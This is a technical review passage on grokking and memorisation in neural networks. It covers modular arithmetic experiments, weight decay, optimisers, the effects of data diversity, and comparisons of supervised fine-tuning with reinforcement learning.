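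In a grokking run, a network moves from a memorising solution to a generalising one. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks began to generalise while their training loss stayed almost flat. The training steps therefore follow a low-loss path between the two kinds of solution, at least when there is enough data for grokking.

Yongding Tian and colleagues describe grokking as a move from weights that fit only the training cells to weights that also fit the held-out cells. For exact fits, the second group is the same however the experimenter divides the table, because it consists of the weights that fit every cell. These weights therefore still existed when the team kept mirror-image pairs together and grokking disappeared. The division changed which other weights fit the training set, and also the slopes that training followed.

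Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, attribute the delay in grokking to slow movement rather than a barrier. They trained a one-layer transformer on 70% of the table for x² + y modulo 67. Within the first 100 epochs, the distance an average layer's weights moved in 20 epochs fell from about 1 to 0.01, and it eventually fell to about 0.0001. During memorisation, the weights followed a nearly straight path, and slightly disturbed copies of the network stayed close together. These results are consistent with a network moving slowly along a narrow channel. However, because the training set covered so much of the table, the experiment does not show whether the channel still leads to the rule when data is scarce.

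### Both solutions in one network

A network can also contain both the rule and stored examples. Experimenters can reveal this by giving some training pairs wrong answers, which the rule cannot reproduce.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained two-layer networks with quadratic activations on half of the modular addition table, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay or other regularisation, the networks learned modular addition and also memorised the random answers, scoring close to 100% on both the corrupted training set and the held-out pairs, which had correct answers.

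The network used largely different neurons to memorise and to generalise. Doshi and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's weights followed a single wave, and found one group with a clear wave and another without. When they removed neurons starting with the least wave-like, accuracy on the corrupted pairs fell but held-out accuracy stayed high. Starting with the most wave-like had the opposite effect.

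With suitable weight decay, the network first learned both the rule and the exceptions, then lost the exceptions. Training accuracy dropped from 100% to about 65% because the network now gave the true answers for training pairs with false labels, while held-out accuracy stayed at 100%. Weight decay favoured the rule alone even though it fits the corrupted training set worse, because the smaller weights reduced the penalty by more than the extra errors increased the training loss. With too little data or too many false labels, the networks memorised everything and generalised no better than chance.

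*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) found traces of the rule even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. The study trained two-layer ReLU networks on half of the table for M = 113. At this noise level, the networks did poorly on held-out pairs. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron and deleted the rest, held-out accuracy became nearly perfect. The deleted part had mainly stored the false labels.

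This filter uses prior knowledge that the rule consists of waves, and it would leave a wave in each neuron even if the weights were random. But with random weights, the waves for the two inputs and the output would have unrelated phases. Liu and Lu checked the phases in networks trained with 30% false labels and found that the two input phases added up to the output phase, as the rule requires. This suggests that the rule was already in those networks before filtering.

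Selecting whole neurons worked much worse than filtering frequencies. Liu and Lu conclude that the rule and the stored labels are entangled across neurons. Doshi and colleagues found a cleaner separation between the two, perhaps because they used squaring neurons and less noise.

False labels are a different problem from narrow data. Even with 80% random errors and M = 113, the correct answer is about 28 times as common as any particular wrong one, and the training set still covers the whole table. Although these experiments show that a network can learn the rule while memorising, they do not establish that a network trained on a single answer contains the rule.

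Clean but scarce data can also produce intermediate results. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 113. A network with 64 units per layer needed about 3,000 training pairs for nearly perfect held-out accuracy, and one with 32 units needed about 4,000. With up to about 1,000 fewer pairs, each network's accuracy was intermediate. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a mixture of memorising and generalising mechanisms. But their curves average 11 random starts, so some of the intermediate values could come from averaging runs that succeeded with runs that failed.

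### Flatness does not identify the rule

A common idea is that flat solutions generalise better, because small changes to their weights hardly affect the loss. Tian proves that for groups with more than two elements, every structured peak of the energy on complete data is flat in at least one direction. In modular addition, for example, the waves can shift without changing the energy.

For M = 71, a neuron with weights of fixed length can move in 141 independent directions. At a wave, only two of them are flat, one for the phase of each input's weights. The energy falls in the other 139.

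A memorising neuron can be much flatter. When all the pairs in a training set have the same answer and are equally frequent, every way of dividing a squaring neuron's budget is equally good. A neuron that stores a single pair then has 70 flat directions for M = 71. Some of them lead to waves, so on this data the stored pair and the wave belong to one connected set of maxima.

Missing inputs also create flat directions in the training loss. If 4 never occurs as the first number, the weights from that input can take any value without changing the loss. In a network with 2,048 hidden neurons, that gives 2,048 flat directions, none of which results from the network having learned addition.

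Flatness did not identify the better strategy in the experiments by Juneja and colleagues either, where a solution's sharpness poorly predicted its performance on the difficult sentences. Sharpness also depends on how a network divides its weights between layers. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes the curvature of the loss without changing any of the network's answers.

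The learning coefficient λ, from singular learning theory, is a more careful measure. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. For an ordinary quadratic minimum, λ is half the number of weights, and each completely flat direction lowers it by one half. Solutions with a smaller λ therefore have a larger volume of weights around them at very low loss.

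The volume of weight space that each kind of solution occupies could help to explain why training finds the rule at all. According to earlier work that Chan and colleagues build on, generalising solutions occupy far more of that space than memorising ones in their modular task. The rule is only one of many ways to complete the table, but many more settings of the weights may compute it than compute the alternatives.

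A learning coefficient also depends on the data used to measure it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) distinguishes the standard coefficient, which is measured over the whole data distribution, from a refined coefficient measured over a subset. In modular addition, measuring the coefficient on both the training cells and the complete table could show which flat directions exist only because cells are missing from the training data.

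## What moves a network out of a memorising solution?

A network that has memorised its training set may keep that solution because almost no gradient is left, or because the gradient leads only to other memorising solutions. Weight decay changes the objective so that some gradient remains. Different starting weights or optimisers change the path of training. New examples change the loss landscape, and only they can create a structured optimum where the old data had none.

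### Weight decay leaves an error to learn from

At the end of Tian's lazy stage, the hidden layer receives a gradient only if weight decay has kept the output layer from fitting the labels perfectly. The output layer settles where the pull of the data on its weights balances the pull towards zero:

Fᵀ(Y − FV) = ηV

Solving for the error gives

Y − FV = η(FFᵀ + ηI)⁻¹Y

When the weight decay η is small, the error and the gradient at the hidden layer are both proportional to η. In a network with one training example labelled 1 and one neuron with activation 1 and outgoing weight v, training without weight decay ends at v = 1 with no error. With η = 0.0002, it ends at v = 1/1.0002 with an error of about 0.0002, and the gradient at the neuron is about the same size.

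The proportionality holds only if random features can fit every training pair. The same formula implies that a network with far fewer neurons than training pairs still has some error, and therefore some gradient, even without weight decay.

Tian describes weight decay as the learning rate of feature learning, so the time to generalise should be inversely proportional to the weight decay η. Xu measured this time on addition modulo 71, training on 40% of the pairs.

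| Weight decay η | Runs | Median epoch at 50% held-out accuracy | η × epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 15 | Not within 400 epochs | – |
| **0.00001** | 1 | 1,094 | 0.011 |
| **0.00005** | 5 | 312 | 0.016 |
| **0.0001** | 5 | 174 | 0.017 |
| **0.0002** | 15 | 102 | 0.020 |
| **0.0005** | 5 | 102 | 0.051 |

The last column would be constant if the time were exactly proportional to 1/η. It varies by less than a factor of two up to η = 0.0002. Above that, stronger weight decay brings no further gain, so something else probably limits the speed. The run at 0.00001 passed 99% at epoch 1,527, earlier than the roughly 2,000 Xu had expected from the result at 0.0001. The Adam optimiser may explain the difference, because it partly compensates for small gradients by taking relatively larger steps.

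The runs without weight decay lasted only 400 epochs, which is too short to prove that they would never generalise. With weight decay of 0.00001, none of five runs had generalised after 600 epochs, but the one that Xu extended did so later. The size of the weight updates is better evidence that training stalls without weight decay. In one run without it, the squared size of the hidden layer's main update direction fell from 4.9 at epoch 25 to 0.00096 at epoch 300. With η = 0.0002, it fell only from 3.6 to 0.73.

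Tian calls weight decay sufficient but not necessary for feature learning. The hidden layer needs enough gradient that carries information about the labels, and it can receive this before the network finishes fitting the training data. A large initial learning rate can strengthen this early gradient. Slowing the fit gives the gradient more time to act, for example by replacing the exponential function that turns scores into probabilities with a linear one. Even with weight decay, the network can still learn features that memorise if the data is poor.

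Weight decay also favours solutions with smaller weights, as in Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument. Xu's experiments changed the remaining error and the preference for small weights together, so they cannot show how much each contributed.

### A better start or a different optimiser

Starting the output weights at zero, which removes the noise from the early gradient, made feature learning up to ten times faster in Tian's deeper networks.

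The Muon optimiser changes the direction of each step. The update to a layer's weight matrix can be split into perpendicular directions, some much stronger than others, and Muon gives them all the same strength. Tian argues that this helps neurons find features that few others have learned. In a simplified model that trains neurons one after another, the expected number of neurons needed to find all L features falls from T₀ to

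2⁻ᵃT₀ + (1 − 2⁻ᵃ)L

where a describes the distribution of the starting weights. For 35 equally likely frequencies and a = 2, that is a fall from about 145 neurons to 63.

Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, compared Muon with AdamW on small tasks that were mostly modular arithmetic. Networks reached 95% held-out accuracy after an average of 103 epochs with Muon and 153 with AdamW. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, separated Muon's equalising step from a factor that rescales each layer's update. The table gives the average number of steps to 95% held-out accuracy on arithmetic modulo 97, with 40% of the pairs in the training set.

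| Task | AdamW | Muon | Muon without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Addition** | 2,372 | 1,856 | 1,744 |
| **Multiplication** | 2,250 | 1,850 | 1,710 |
| **Subtraction** | 5,850 | 8,925 | 6,230 |

Muon's advantage therefore depends on the task. On subtraction, one of the five Muon runs never reached 95% accuracy. On addition, Muon's lead in reaching 95% also disappeared at three times the learning rate. At the original rate, however, accuracy on addition held up better under Muon than under AdamW, where it often fell below 95% again after first reaching it.

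AdamW also learned the rule in all of these tasks, so the comparisons show how much faster a network can learn it with Muon. They do not show that Muon can help when the data is too narrow for any optimiser to find the rule.

### Where narrow data does its damage

Retraining only part of a network can show which part has failed. Behnia and colleagues did this in their fact-recall task, where each fact appears in one of ten templates in the narrow data and in nine of them in the diverse data. They took a four-layer transformer trained on narrow data, froze everything except the output layer, and retrained that layer from scratch on diverse data. Performance on unseen templates barely improved.

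In the reverse experiment, researchers froze the features of a network trained on diverse data and trained a new output layer on narrow data. The network performed perfectly on unseen templates. Narrow data can therefore train a good output layer if the features already separate the facts from their templates. Narrow data damages the layers below, and retraining only the output layer on better data does not repair them.

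When Behnia and colleagues unfroze the good features and continued training the whole network on narrow data, performance declined, as it had in their one-layer transformer.

Behnia and colleagues conclude that low diversity corrupts the features. The decline after unfreezing supports this, but the retrained output layer may have failed for another reason. A network that never left the lazy stage would never have formed useful features, so a new output layer would probably fail there too. Retraining the output layer of an untrained network would provide a baseline.

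They also tried to repair individual parts during training on narrow data. Supplying the diversely trained network's attention patterns, which determine which parts of its input the model draws information from, almost completely fixed the placement of facts and greatly improved the background predictions. Copying and freezing that network's input layer had a similar effect. Neither change restored recall of the facts unless they also copied the output layer. An output layer trained on narrow data had succeeded when all the features were frozen, but when some of the layers below are still learning, they and the output layer can adapt to each other in ways that work only for the training combinations.

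A similar failure occurs in language models. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models (trained them further) on unfamiliar facts about biomedicine and academic publications. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required chaining two of them.

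The researchers then copied a model's internal representation of the entity in the question from one layer to another, without changing any weights. With the best choice of layers, chaining accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. In the smallest Qwen model, it rose from 7.8% to 44.0% on the biomedical facts. The models had evidently stored usable information in layers where the chaining mechanism could not access it. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose the layers by testing which ones produced correct answers.

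Dai and colleagues suggest that once a model has memorised the facts, the loss becomes too small to drive further changes. They therefore added a term to the objective that pulls the representation in a middle layer towards the one in a deeper layer. This nearly doubled chaining accuracy in Qwen models without harming recall or requiring new facts. This repair is possible because the pretrained model can already chain facts and has stored the new ones in a usable form.

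### Varying what the training data held constant

If some feature of the input never changes during training, a network can ignore it without any extra loss. Varying that feature raises the training loss of networks that ignore it, which removes some memorising solutions from the minima of that loss.

Yudin (2026), in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, trained a two-layer transformer on addition problems modulo 97, written as text and read one character at a time. After training on half of the number pairs, the network answered 96.8% of the held-out pairs correctly in the familiar format. Accuracy fell to 0.7% when extra text moved the problem eight characters to the right, and to 1.2% when the sentence templates were unfamiliar. The network had learned a rule that worked on new pairs, but only in the format of the training examples.

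Yudin then trained networks on four versions of each pair, with the problem starting anywhere from the 10th to the 70th character, and penalised disagreement between the versions. For one network, Yudin also varied the sentence templates and put special markers around the problem.

| Training | Starts at 0 | Starts at 8 | Starts at 16 | Starts at 64 | Unfamiliar templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
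| **Fixed format** | 99.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| **Varied positions** | 5.7% | 8.0% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 60.3% |
| **Varied positions and templates, with markers** | 5.0% | 22.3% | 96.7% | 99.3% | 80.5% |

Varied positions also helped with unfamiliar sentences, probably because the surrounding sentence moves the problem to a new position. Yudin added the templates and markers together, and no comparison isolates template diversity, so the further gain from 60.3% to 80.5% may come from either or both.

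The networks trained on varied positions almost always failed when the problem started at the first position, the only one where the fixed-format network succeeded. More variety widened the range of positions at which the networks could add, but they learned to add only within the range covered by their training data, instead of learning that position doesn't matter.

### Varied prompts for language models

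The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became the slogan of the debate about fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers and training rewards the good ones. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that the supervised models in the original comparison were trained without long worked reasoning.

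*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The supervised models solved Sokoban puzzles in the original format, but their success rate fell to zero when the prompt renamed the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right".

The models could still solve the puzzles. They kept using the old commands, and when the researchers scored those as valid, a Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time. The prompt had defined the commands the same way in every training example, so the model could learn the task without using the definitions. Lin and colleagues then replaced the four commands with random words in each example and defined those words in the prompt. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates.

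| Training | Original commands | Letters as commands | Larger grid | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed prompts, answers only** | 98% | 0% | 64% | 19% |
| **Varied prompts, answers only** | 91% | 92% | 53% | 9% |
| **Fixed prompts, worked reasoning** | 100% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| **Varied prompts, worked reasoning** | 100% | 97% | 74% | 40% |
| **RL after brief supervised training** | 90% | 76% | 34% | 10% |

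Varied prompts fixed the failures on renamed commands but did not help with harder puzzles. Similarly, in the card game, a Llama model trained on varied values for the face cards handled a new value of 5 in 64% of cases, up from zero, but handled a value of 12, which was outside its training range, in only 10%. Variety helped with the feature that was varied, roughly within the range the examples covered.

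Supervised training with varied prompts and worked reasoning beat RL in every column of the table, but RL was not a strong baseline. A Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of puzzles even in the original format. The researchers also chose each model's best checkpoint by its average score on nearly all of these tests, which inflates every method's scores.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied how the amount of training data affects generalisation. They trained a Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct answer per problem, about 15,000 examples, gave a smaller improvement. But RL had generated eight answers per problem, and when the supervised training set contained as many answers as RL had used, about 138,000,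 the two methods generalised about equally well. Supervised training on a mixture of answers from two models did better than RL.

The larger training sets contained more of the rarer solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often in the tests. This supports an explanation based on coverage, but the number of examples also grew. About 98,000 of the added answers were wrong, though they may have contained useful steps. In the best mixture, 90% of the answers came from a model already trained with RL, so the result doesn't show that supervised training can do without RL.

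Hou and colleagues also prove a theorem about coverage in a one-layer model. Each question has K correct answers, which stand for different solution methods, and the supervised examples mostly show one of them. If each tested method makes up at least 1/log K of a question's examples, the error after training is of order K⁻³. If a tested method's share is at most 1/K, the model succeeds at most half the time. Because the shares add up to 1, at most log K methods can meet the higher threshold, which means six methods when K is 1,000. The theorem therefore shows why missing methods matter, but it does not guarantee that supervised training can cover all of them.

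### Paraphrases and explanations

Paraphrasing facts in the training data helps move a network out of a memorising solution, as varying the prompts does for instructions. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on synthetic biographies. Adding reworded versions raised recall of the facts from 9.7% to 96.6%, according to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) notes that five versions were enough.

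Later results on more complex material are less dramatic. Lee and colleagues continued training existing models on 36 scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports published after the models' original training data. They compared repetition and paraphrases with explanations in the style of a blog, a textbook and an online question-and-answer site, using the same amount of text about the documents in each case. The table gives a seven-billion-weight model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, in the setting closest to its original training.

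| Text about the documents | Stated facts | Inferences from the facts |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| **Original, repeated** | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| **Original and nine paraphrases** | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| **Original, paraphrases and explanations** | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| **Explanations only** | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases made almost no difference here. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases help mainly when each training step uses a small batch of text, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Explanations helped more, although they contained the exact words of the answers less often than the original documents did. The benefit was small in a model with one billion weights and grew with model size.

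The explanations may spell out connections that the original text leaves to the reader. If so, they give the model new evidence about how the facts relate, which rewording alone does not. The model trained only on explanations was worse at completing sentences with the original wording, so the best data depends on whether the aim is to reproduce a text or to use its content.

### When no structured optimum exists

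Most interventions that leave the data unchanged work only if training can still reach a structured solution. In Tian's account, weight decay sets how fast a neuron climbs its energy function, but the training pairs determine where the peaks are. Tian also proves that Muon stops only where the ordinary gradient vanishes, so it cannot add a peak. A smaller learning rate can keep a neuron near a structured peak, as in the experiment at M = 127, but only if that peak exists.

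In the extreme case of a single answer and centred labels, every neuron's energy is zero, so weight decay, better starting weights and a different optimiser have no signal to strengthen.

The addition rule is a global minimum of the unpenalised training loss, so a network could reach it through a lucky initialisation or a large perturbation. But that loss is just as low for other solutions that fit the training data and fill the blank cells differently. Weight decay favours smaller weights, but on data this narrow the rule may not be the solution with the smallest weights, and in the ungrokking experiments networks lost a rule they had already learned.

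A transplant can supply structured features that narrow data would not produce, if those features stay frozen. But they come from a network trained on diverse data, so the missing information still comes from other examples.

New data has to supply what the original data lacked. For squaring neurons in modular addition, adding all the pairs for a second answer is enough to bring back one wave, but the output layer also needs examples of every answer it will have to produce. More copies of the original pairs don't meet either requirement.
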